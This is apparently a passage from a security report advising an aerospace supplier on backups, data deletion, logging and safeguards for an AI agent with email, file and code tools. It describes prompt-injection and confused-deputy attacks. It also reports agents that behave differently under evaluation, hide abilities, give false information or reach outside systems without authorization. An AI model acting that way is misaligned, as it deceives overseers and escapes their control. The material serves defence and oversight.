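The agencies give deployers emergency controls but do not say who may shut the system down, how to save evidence or when to restore service. The supplier should settle these points in advance and rehearse the plan once a year. The agencies also suggest automating some responses. That suits blocking a single account, because after a mistake one engineer would only have to make a telephone call. If the system automatically closed every connection, an attacker could shut down the assistant by setting off the alert.

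### Backups that nobody can change

The agencies recommend immutable backup storage for "every object, especially log data", depending on the system's requirements. Nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete a file in such storage before a set date. The agencies recommend it because criminals who demand ransoms often destroy backups first, and intruders delete log entries to hide what they did.

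An immutable backup preserves everything saved to it, including any poisoned documents. Having a backup also does not prove that the supplier can restore the system, so the administrator should occasionally rebuild the assistant from backup on a test machine.

The agencies recommend only immutable storage under their heading "high availability and disaster recovery". It helps with recovery but does little for availability. If the graphics processors fail, the supplier's engineers will have no assistant until replacement processors arrive, however good the backups are. A manufacturer can probably manage without one for a week. An organization that cannot wait that long needs a second server, which the agencies do not mention.

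### Deleting data from an unchangeable backup

The agencies also call for "autonomous and irretrievable deletion" of components such as training models and cryptographic keys, with no "retention or remnants", once a process that exposes them has finished. At the supplier, this would apply to the copies of the model that the training software saves during fine-tuning. The supplier can delete these copies without conflict if it keeps the training folder out of the backups.

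Suppose an aircraft manufacturer ends its contract and requires the supplier to delete all its test reports. By then the reports are in the document folders, the search index, the logs and several months of backups that nobody can alter.

One solution is to lock each backup for a limited time. If every lock lasts 90 days, the supplier can delete the last backup copy 90 days after it deletes the originals. The supplier should write that delay into its contracts, because it can't promise immediate deletion. The lock also has to last long enough for the supplier to discover an attack, and poisoning may go unnoticed for months.

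The faster solution is cryptographic erasure, in which the supplier encrypts the data before backing it up and later destroys the key. The encrypted file stays in the backup, but nobody can read it.

Whether this works depends on how the supplier arranges its keys. If it stores each file's encrypted key beside the file, both end up in the unchangeable backup, and the supplier can't delete the file key. It would have to destroy the master key in its hardware security module, which would also make every other file that depends on that key unreadable. To avoid this, the supplier needs a separate master key for each aircraft program, and for logs perhaps one for each program and month.

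Every copy of the master key must also be destroyed. If three people hold shares and any two shares can recover the key, destroying one share leaves the key recoverable. The supplier can do nothing about an intruder who copied both the file and its key before the deletion.

### What NIST's current guidance requires

NIST's current standard is the second revision of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 version in September 2025. It describes sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". This is a more realistic standard than "irretrievable". The supplier has to decide which attackers it wants to stop, since a foreign intelligence service can put much more effort into recovering data than someone who buys a used disk.

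The standard allows cryptographic erasure under certain conditions. The data-erasure company BitRaser lists sections on encryption strength, software quality, key destruction and records of each operation. The organization must destroy all related keys, including those that encrypt other keys. A supplier that destroyed only a file key and left an encrypted copy of that key in the backup would not meet this condition. Cryptographic erasure also can't work if the supplier ever wrote the data to the disk unencrypted.

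Another erasure company, Blancco, says the revision separates verification, which confirms that the operation finished, from validation, which confirms that it made the data unreadable. For verification, the supplier could keep the security module's record that it deleted the key. For validation, it could try to restore the deleted reports from backup and check that the attempt fails. The attempt could fail even if a forgotten copy of the key exists elsewhere, so the supplier also needs a complete list of where its keys are.

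Both companies sell products for this work, so they have a reason to make the requirements sound demanding. But NIST itself says the revision deals with how far to trust vendors' methods and shifts the focus from individual disks to an organization-wide program. A small manufacturer could meet the aim of such a program with a short written policy, a named person and a record of each deletion.

Neither solution removes what a fine-tuned model has learned. If the supplier fine-tuned a model on the aircraft manufacturer's reports, it must delete the resulting weights and their archived copies, then fine-tune the public model again without the reports. Deletion is much easier if each aircraft program has its own model, and easier still if the reports were used only for document search.

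### Full logs and confidentiality

A complete log can become a second archive of confidential documents without the folder permissions, so anyone who reads it sees material from both aircraft programs. Logs also have market value. Foreign buyers have purchased records of other people's conversations with AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

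The supplier can reduce the danger by splitting each log entry into two parts. The first, which security staff can read every day, records who asked, when, which documents the search used and whether an alert went off. The second holds the full text, encrypted with the key for that program and month, and two people must approve before anyone opens it. The alerting software checks each question before it is encrypted, so it doesn't need access to the stored text.

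The supplier could also log a document's identifier and hash instead of copying the passage. This saves space and avoids making another copy of confidential text, but it only works if the supplier keeps the exact version that the model read. Otherwise an attacker could plant an instruction in a report, wait for the model to act on it and then remove it.

The agencies give no retention periods. A reasonable starting point for the supplier might be:

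| Record | How long to keep it unchangeable | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, when, and which documents the search used | Two years | Ordinary deletion when the lock ends |
| Full questions and answers | 90 days | Destroy the key for that program and month |
| Release records and hashes | As long as the assistant is in use | Ordinary deletion afterwards |
| Old versions of the weights | One year | Destroy the version's key |
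| Copies saved during fine-tuning | Not backed up | Delete when fine-tuning ends |

The supplier has to suspend this schedule during an investigation, or it may destroy evidence the investigators need. Full automation is also risky because an intruder who can trigger the destruction of keys can make the whole archive unreadable in seconds, without encrypting anything. The supplier could let software propose each deletion, require two people to approve it, and wait a week before the security module destroys the key. This is less "autonomous" than the agencies ask for, but a mistaken deletion can't be undone once the key is destroyed.

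## AI agents that use tools and take actions

So far the supplier's assistant can only answer questions and draft text, so its mistakes do no harm until a person acts on them. Suppose the supplier lets it send email, read and change files, and edit the repository that holds the company's test-analysis code. The assistant is then an AI agent, and it can do damage before anyone reads its output.

An engineer might ask the agent to correct the program that plots salt-water tests and to email the new chart to Maria in quality control. The work runs in a loop:

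1. The agent software sends the model the engineer's request and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, for instance to open a file.
3. The agent software carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and chooses the next step, until it reports that the task is finished.

The model still produces only text. The agent software holds the passwords and performs the actions, so most of the new protection belongs there. The supplier should run that software on a separate server. The inference server can then keep its short allow list and its cap on outgoing data. The agent server needs a route to the mail system, but it has no access to the weights.

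### Which 2024 measures survive

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners tells deployers to manage "risks to and from the AI system", but nearly all of its measures deal with risks to the system.

| Measure in the 2024 guidance | What happens when the model becomes an agent |
|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and encryption for the weights | Works as before |
| Phishing-resistant login and patching | Works as before |
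| Backups that nobody can alter | Works, and matters more, because an agent can overwrite files |
| Access control | Must give the agent its own identity and rights |
| Allow lists | Must cover actions as well as connections |
| Sandboxing | Must confine each tool as well as the inference server |
| Testing before launch | Must check what the agent does as well as what it answers |
| Logging | Must record every use of a tool and its result |
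| Rollback | Restores the model and its settings, but can't recall an email |
| A person's approval before risky actions | Missing |
| Cutting outbound connections in an emergency | Missing |
| Vetting of outside tools | Missing, although the supply-chain advice covers models and data |

The 2024 guidance mentions keeping a human in the loop only for rollbacks and for AI that helps automate security work.

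Allow lists need the most rethinking. A firewall can let the agent server connect to the mail server, but it can't tell whether a message is going to Maria or to a competitor. The cap on outgoing data doesn't help either. At 1 Mbit/s, a 50-kilobyte test report leaves in 0.4 seconds. The supplier therefore needs rules about actions, which the agent software enforces outside the model:

| Tool | Allowed | Allowed after a person approves | Forbidden |
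|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Drafting; sending to colleagues on the same aircraft program | Sending to anyone else | Changing forwarding rules |
| Files | Reading; saving new files | Overwriting or deleting | Changing folder permissions |
| Code repository | Reading; proposing a change | Adding the change to the main version | Publishing code; changing the agent's own settings |

These rules set the most the agent may ever do. On a particular task it should have less. If E is the set of actions the engineer may take, A the set the agent may take, and T the set the task requires, the software should permit only

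E ∩ A ∩ T

which means the actions that belong to all three sets. An engineer on the second aircraft program may delete her program's reports, but the agent may not delete anything unapproved, and plotting a chart requires no deletion. For this task, the agent can read her program's test data, edit one program and write to Maria.

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read a subcontractor's report, open confidential files and send outside email could follow an instruction planted in the report and email the files to an outsider. Once an agent has read an outside document, the supplier can prevent this by blocking it from sending outside email for the rest of the task.

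### Why cutting inbound connections is not enough

The 2024 guidance's emergency step is to cut all inbound connections. This works well for a chatbot, which responds only when it receives a question. But an agent that already has its task can continue without further input, and it causes harm through outbound connections, by sending a message, changing a file or calling another service.

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several laboratories reached outside systems without authorization, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices that are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents but can also apply to deployers, according to National Law Review.

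Suppose an engineer at the supplier notices that the agent is emailing test reports to an unknown address. Closing the inbound routes would stop new tasks and leave the current one running. The administrator needs to do more:

1. Stop the agent software, including scheduled tasks and any further agents it has started.
2. Cancel the agent's credentials on the mail server, the file server and the code repository.
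3. Close the agent server's outbound routes, except the one to the log server.
4. Hold unsent email and proposed code changes until somebody has checked them.

Cancelling credentials matters because a copied credential would still work from another machine. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent, because it may be connected to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, and that NIST plans separate guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

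None of the four steps can recall a message once it has been delivered. To give itself time to intervene, the supplier can have its mail server hold every message from the agent to an outside address for ten minutes. An engineer waiting for a reply from a subcontractor will hardly notice the delay.

### The five risk groups in the 2026 guidance

The agencies that wrote the 2024 guidance, except the FBI, addressed these gaps in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The NSA dates the document 30 April 2026, while NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives 1 May, probably because of the time difference.

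The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than its work requires, or an attacker steals its credentials. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts uses a minor tool that an attacker has taken over. The attacker inherits the agent's rights and can approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.
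- **Design and configuration.** The system is set up badly from the start, for instance with weak separation between agents or with permissions that it checks only once.
- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates, because updates require restarts.
- **Structure.** Agents and tools depend on one another, so a false result from one can spread to the rest. If the supplier's agent misreads a test and a purchasing agent trusts the result, the company orders the wrong coating.
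- **Accountability.** After something goes wrong, nobody can work out which agent, tool or person caused it. Long, repetitive logs make this harder.

The groups overlap, since the purchasing example involves bad configuration and misplaced trust between agents as much as excessive privilege. The agencies use hypothetical scenarios and give no figures for how often such failures happen, so the list is more useful for finding gaps in a threat model than for deciding which gap to close first.

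### What the agencies add on privileges

In 2024 the agencies recommended access control to limit the AI system to "authorized personnel only". That rule restricts who may use the system but doesn't specify what the system may do on their behalf.

The 2026 guidance treats each agent as a separate user with its own cryptographic keys. The deployer keeps a register of approved agents and refuses any agent or key that is not on it. Agents may not change their own privileges. For high-impact actions, they receive credentials only when they need them, and the system rechecks identity and permission at every request.

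The repeated check would matter if an engineer at the supplier started a long task on Monday and moved to another aircraft program on Tuesday. An agent that checked her access rights only at the start would keep opening her old program's files, while one that checked at each request would lose access as soon as somebody updated her record.

Separate identities also help against confused deputy attacks, in which a user with few rights tries to get an agent to misuse its broader ones. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. Somebody outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs, destroying evidence. The system would have refused the deletion if it had checked the user's rights as well as the agent's.

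### What they add on behaviour

The 2024 guidance relies heavily on testing, which assumes that the system will behave in use much as it did in the tests.

In the 2026 guidance, the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities. They advise deployers to vary the test conditions, keep evaluating after launch, and flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. For example, software could compare the agent's stated plan with the log of its tool use. If the plan mentions one chart but the log shows 40 opened files, the task should stop.

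Comparing an agent's stated plan with its actions requires a log that the agent can't edit, and the agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs. The comparison won't detect an agent that states a harmful plan openly and then carries it out, so the supplier still needs to limit what any plan may include.

Some of the other advice is weaker. The agencies suggest using a secondary agent to check new tasks against the organization's policy, but a planted instruction that works on one language model may also work on another. They still recommend filters against prompt injection, but now say that such controls "can partially mitigate" common risks, which is more accurate than their unqualified advice of 2024.

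### Starting small and asking for approval

For deployment, the agencies mainly advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and widening an agent's access and independence in stages, as evaluations justify it. An agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. It should use only approved versions of approved tools. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organization may be able to simplify or drop the task.

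An agent should need a person's approval before taking any action where an error could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requiring approval for outgoing data partly fills the gap in the 2024 emergency step, because a person checks the transfer beforehand instead of relying on a shutdown afterwards.

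Human approval is a poor safeguard if reviewers get too many requests. If 200 engineers each give the agent five tasks a day and each task takes 12 tool calls, the agent takes 12,000 actions a day. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take 33 hours. If only 2% need approval, the supplier can review all 240 in four hours, at a minute each. The approval screen should show the real recipient and attachments, taken from the tool request, because the model's own summary could mislead the reviewer.

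The agencies go further in their introduction, saying that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out most of what the supplier wants, since its files and email contain many confidential test results. It also seems inconsistent with the pages of advice on privileged credentials and approval for high-stakes actions. The agencies partly explain the inconsistency by saying that controls should prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier work by itself.

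The supplier could follow the advice by giving the agent access to the code repository first. The agent would work on a copy of the plotting program with invented test data, and an engineer would review each change. Permission to email outside addresses should come last, if at all.

### The Model Context Protocol

The 2024 guidance does not cover how to connect a model to tools. The most widely used method, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), did not yet exist. Anthropic released it in November 2024, seven months after the guidance, as a common format for messages between AI applications and tools. A company with four AI applications and ten tools might need 40 separate connectors without a common format, but with MCP it needs 14, one for each application and each tool.

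At the supplier, the model would output a request to open a file, and software called a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client would turn the request into a standard message. An MCP server would receive the message, pass it to the right tool and return the result. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls the protocol a de facto standard and says it has spread faster than its security has developed.

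The protocol leaves much of the security to whoever implements it:

- **Identity.** Authorization is optional, and many implementations do without authentication altogether. Those that have it often don't distinguish between permission to read and permission to delete.
- **Credentials.** The protocol does not require credentials to expire, so a stolen one may keep working.
- **Approvals.** After a user has approved an MCP server, its abilities can often change without a new request for consent.
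- **Records.** Many implementations log very little, so an investigator may be unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

The NSA describes a case in which users of an MCP server for GitHub, a service that hosts code, gave the server blanket access to act for them. Its tools could then read private repositories and write to public ones, so a malicious or compromised tool could publish private material. The supplier can avoid this by giving the agent a credential that covers only one repository and doesn't allow publishing.

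This is more concrete evidence than the agencies offered in 2024, but it does not show how common attacks are. The NSA describes its cases as problems "identified and/or exploited", and at least one, involving WhatsApp, was a demonstration by researchers. The NSA also bases its criticism on a version of the protocol from November 2025, so a deployer should check what has changed since.

Most of the NSA's remedies apply familiar security measures to a new setting. It recommends using maintained software, a sandbox for each tool, signed messages that expire, and logs that record who called which tool with what parameters. It also recommends treating each tool's output as untrusted input to the next, and scanning the organization's networks for MCP servers set up without permission. At the supplier, an engineer might have set one up to connect the agent to a calendar and save time.

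A filtering proxy for outgoing connections best addresses the gap in the 2024 guidance. The agent server sends every outside request through the proxy, which allows only listed addresses and methods. The agent could then download a published standard from a listed website but not upload a file to an unlisted one. The proxy can't detect a confidential report being sent to a permitted address, so the supplier still needs approval for outside email.

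The supplier can catch tools that change after approval by extending the hash check it already uses for its model. It would record the hash of each MCP server's code and tool descriptions. If either changed, it would block the server until somebody had reviewed the new version. This works for servers on the supplier's own machines. When another company hosts the server, the supplier can see the descriptions but not the code, which is another reason to follow the NSA's advice to use local servers for private data.

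The NSA's MCP sheet covers how to separate tools that handle health records, financial data and controlled unclassified information. The agency published it on 20 May, according to its press release, less than three weeks after it had joined in advising organizations to keep agents away from sensitive tasks. A deployer who has to choose should start from the earlier, stricter advice and use the MCP sheet as a list of conditions for any exception.

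### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 existing security frameworks on how well they cover systems in which several agents work together. It used a three-point scale and 193 threats in nine categories. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, the software security foundation, scored highest, at 65.3%. Coverage was worst for non-determinism, the tendency of agents to act differently on the same request, which had an average score of 1.231.

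The leading framework's 65.3% is more likely a share of the maximum score than a share of the 193 threats. Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework covered a majority of any category, so none could have covered 126 of the 193. If the lowest mark is 1 and the highest 3, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33.3%, and 65.3% would be an average mark of 1.96, just below the 2 that the researchers set as the minimum they expected.

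The threat list is an unreliable benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model search a description of agent systems, thousands of pages long, for possible threats. It proposed about 1,700, which they later organized into the 193. They mention validation by domain experts in the abstract, but in the method section they describe an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification. They published before finishing their survey of the evidence for each threat.

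Some items are plausible and practical, such as reviewers who approve everything because they get too many requests. Others are speculative, such as the idea that software that speeds up a model's calculations might accidentally remove a safety check. Covering a remote possibility raises a framework's score as much as covering a common attack, unless the scores are weighted by likelihood or harm.

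A low score on this list would be weak evidence against the 2024 guidance, because Nguyen and colleagues told the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single models. That instruction steers the list away from stolen weights, weak passwords and malicious model files, which are the guidance's main subjects. The agencies were writing in 2024 for organizations deploying a single model, and they could hardly have covered agents that share a memory or delegate work to each other.

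Most of the 193 threats will matter to the supplier only if it adds more agents. While it has only one, it would do better to review that agent's permissions for email, files and code one at a time, and to test whether the administrator can cancel all the agent's credentials within a few minutes.
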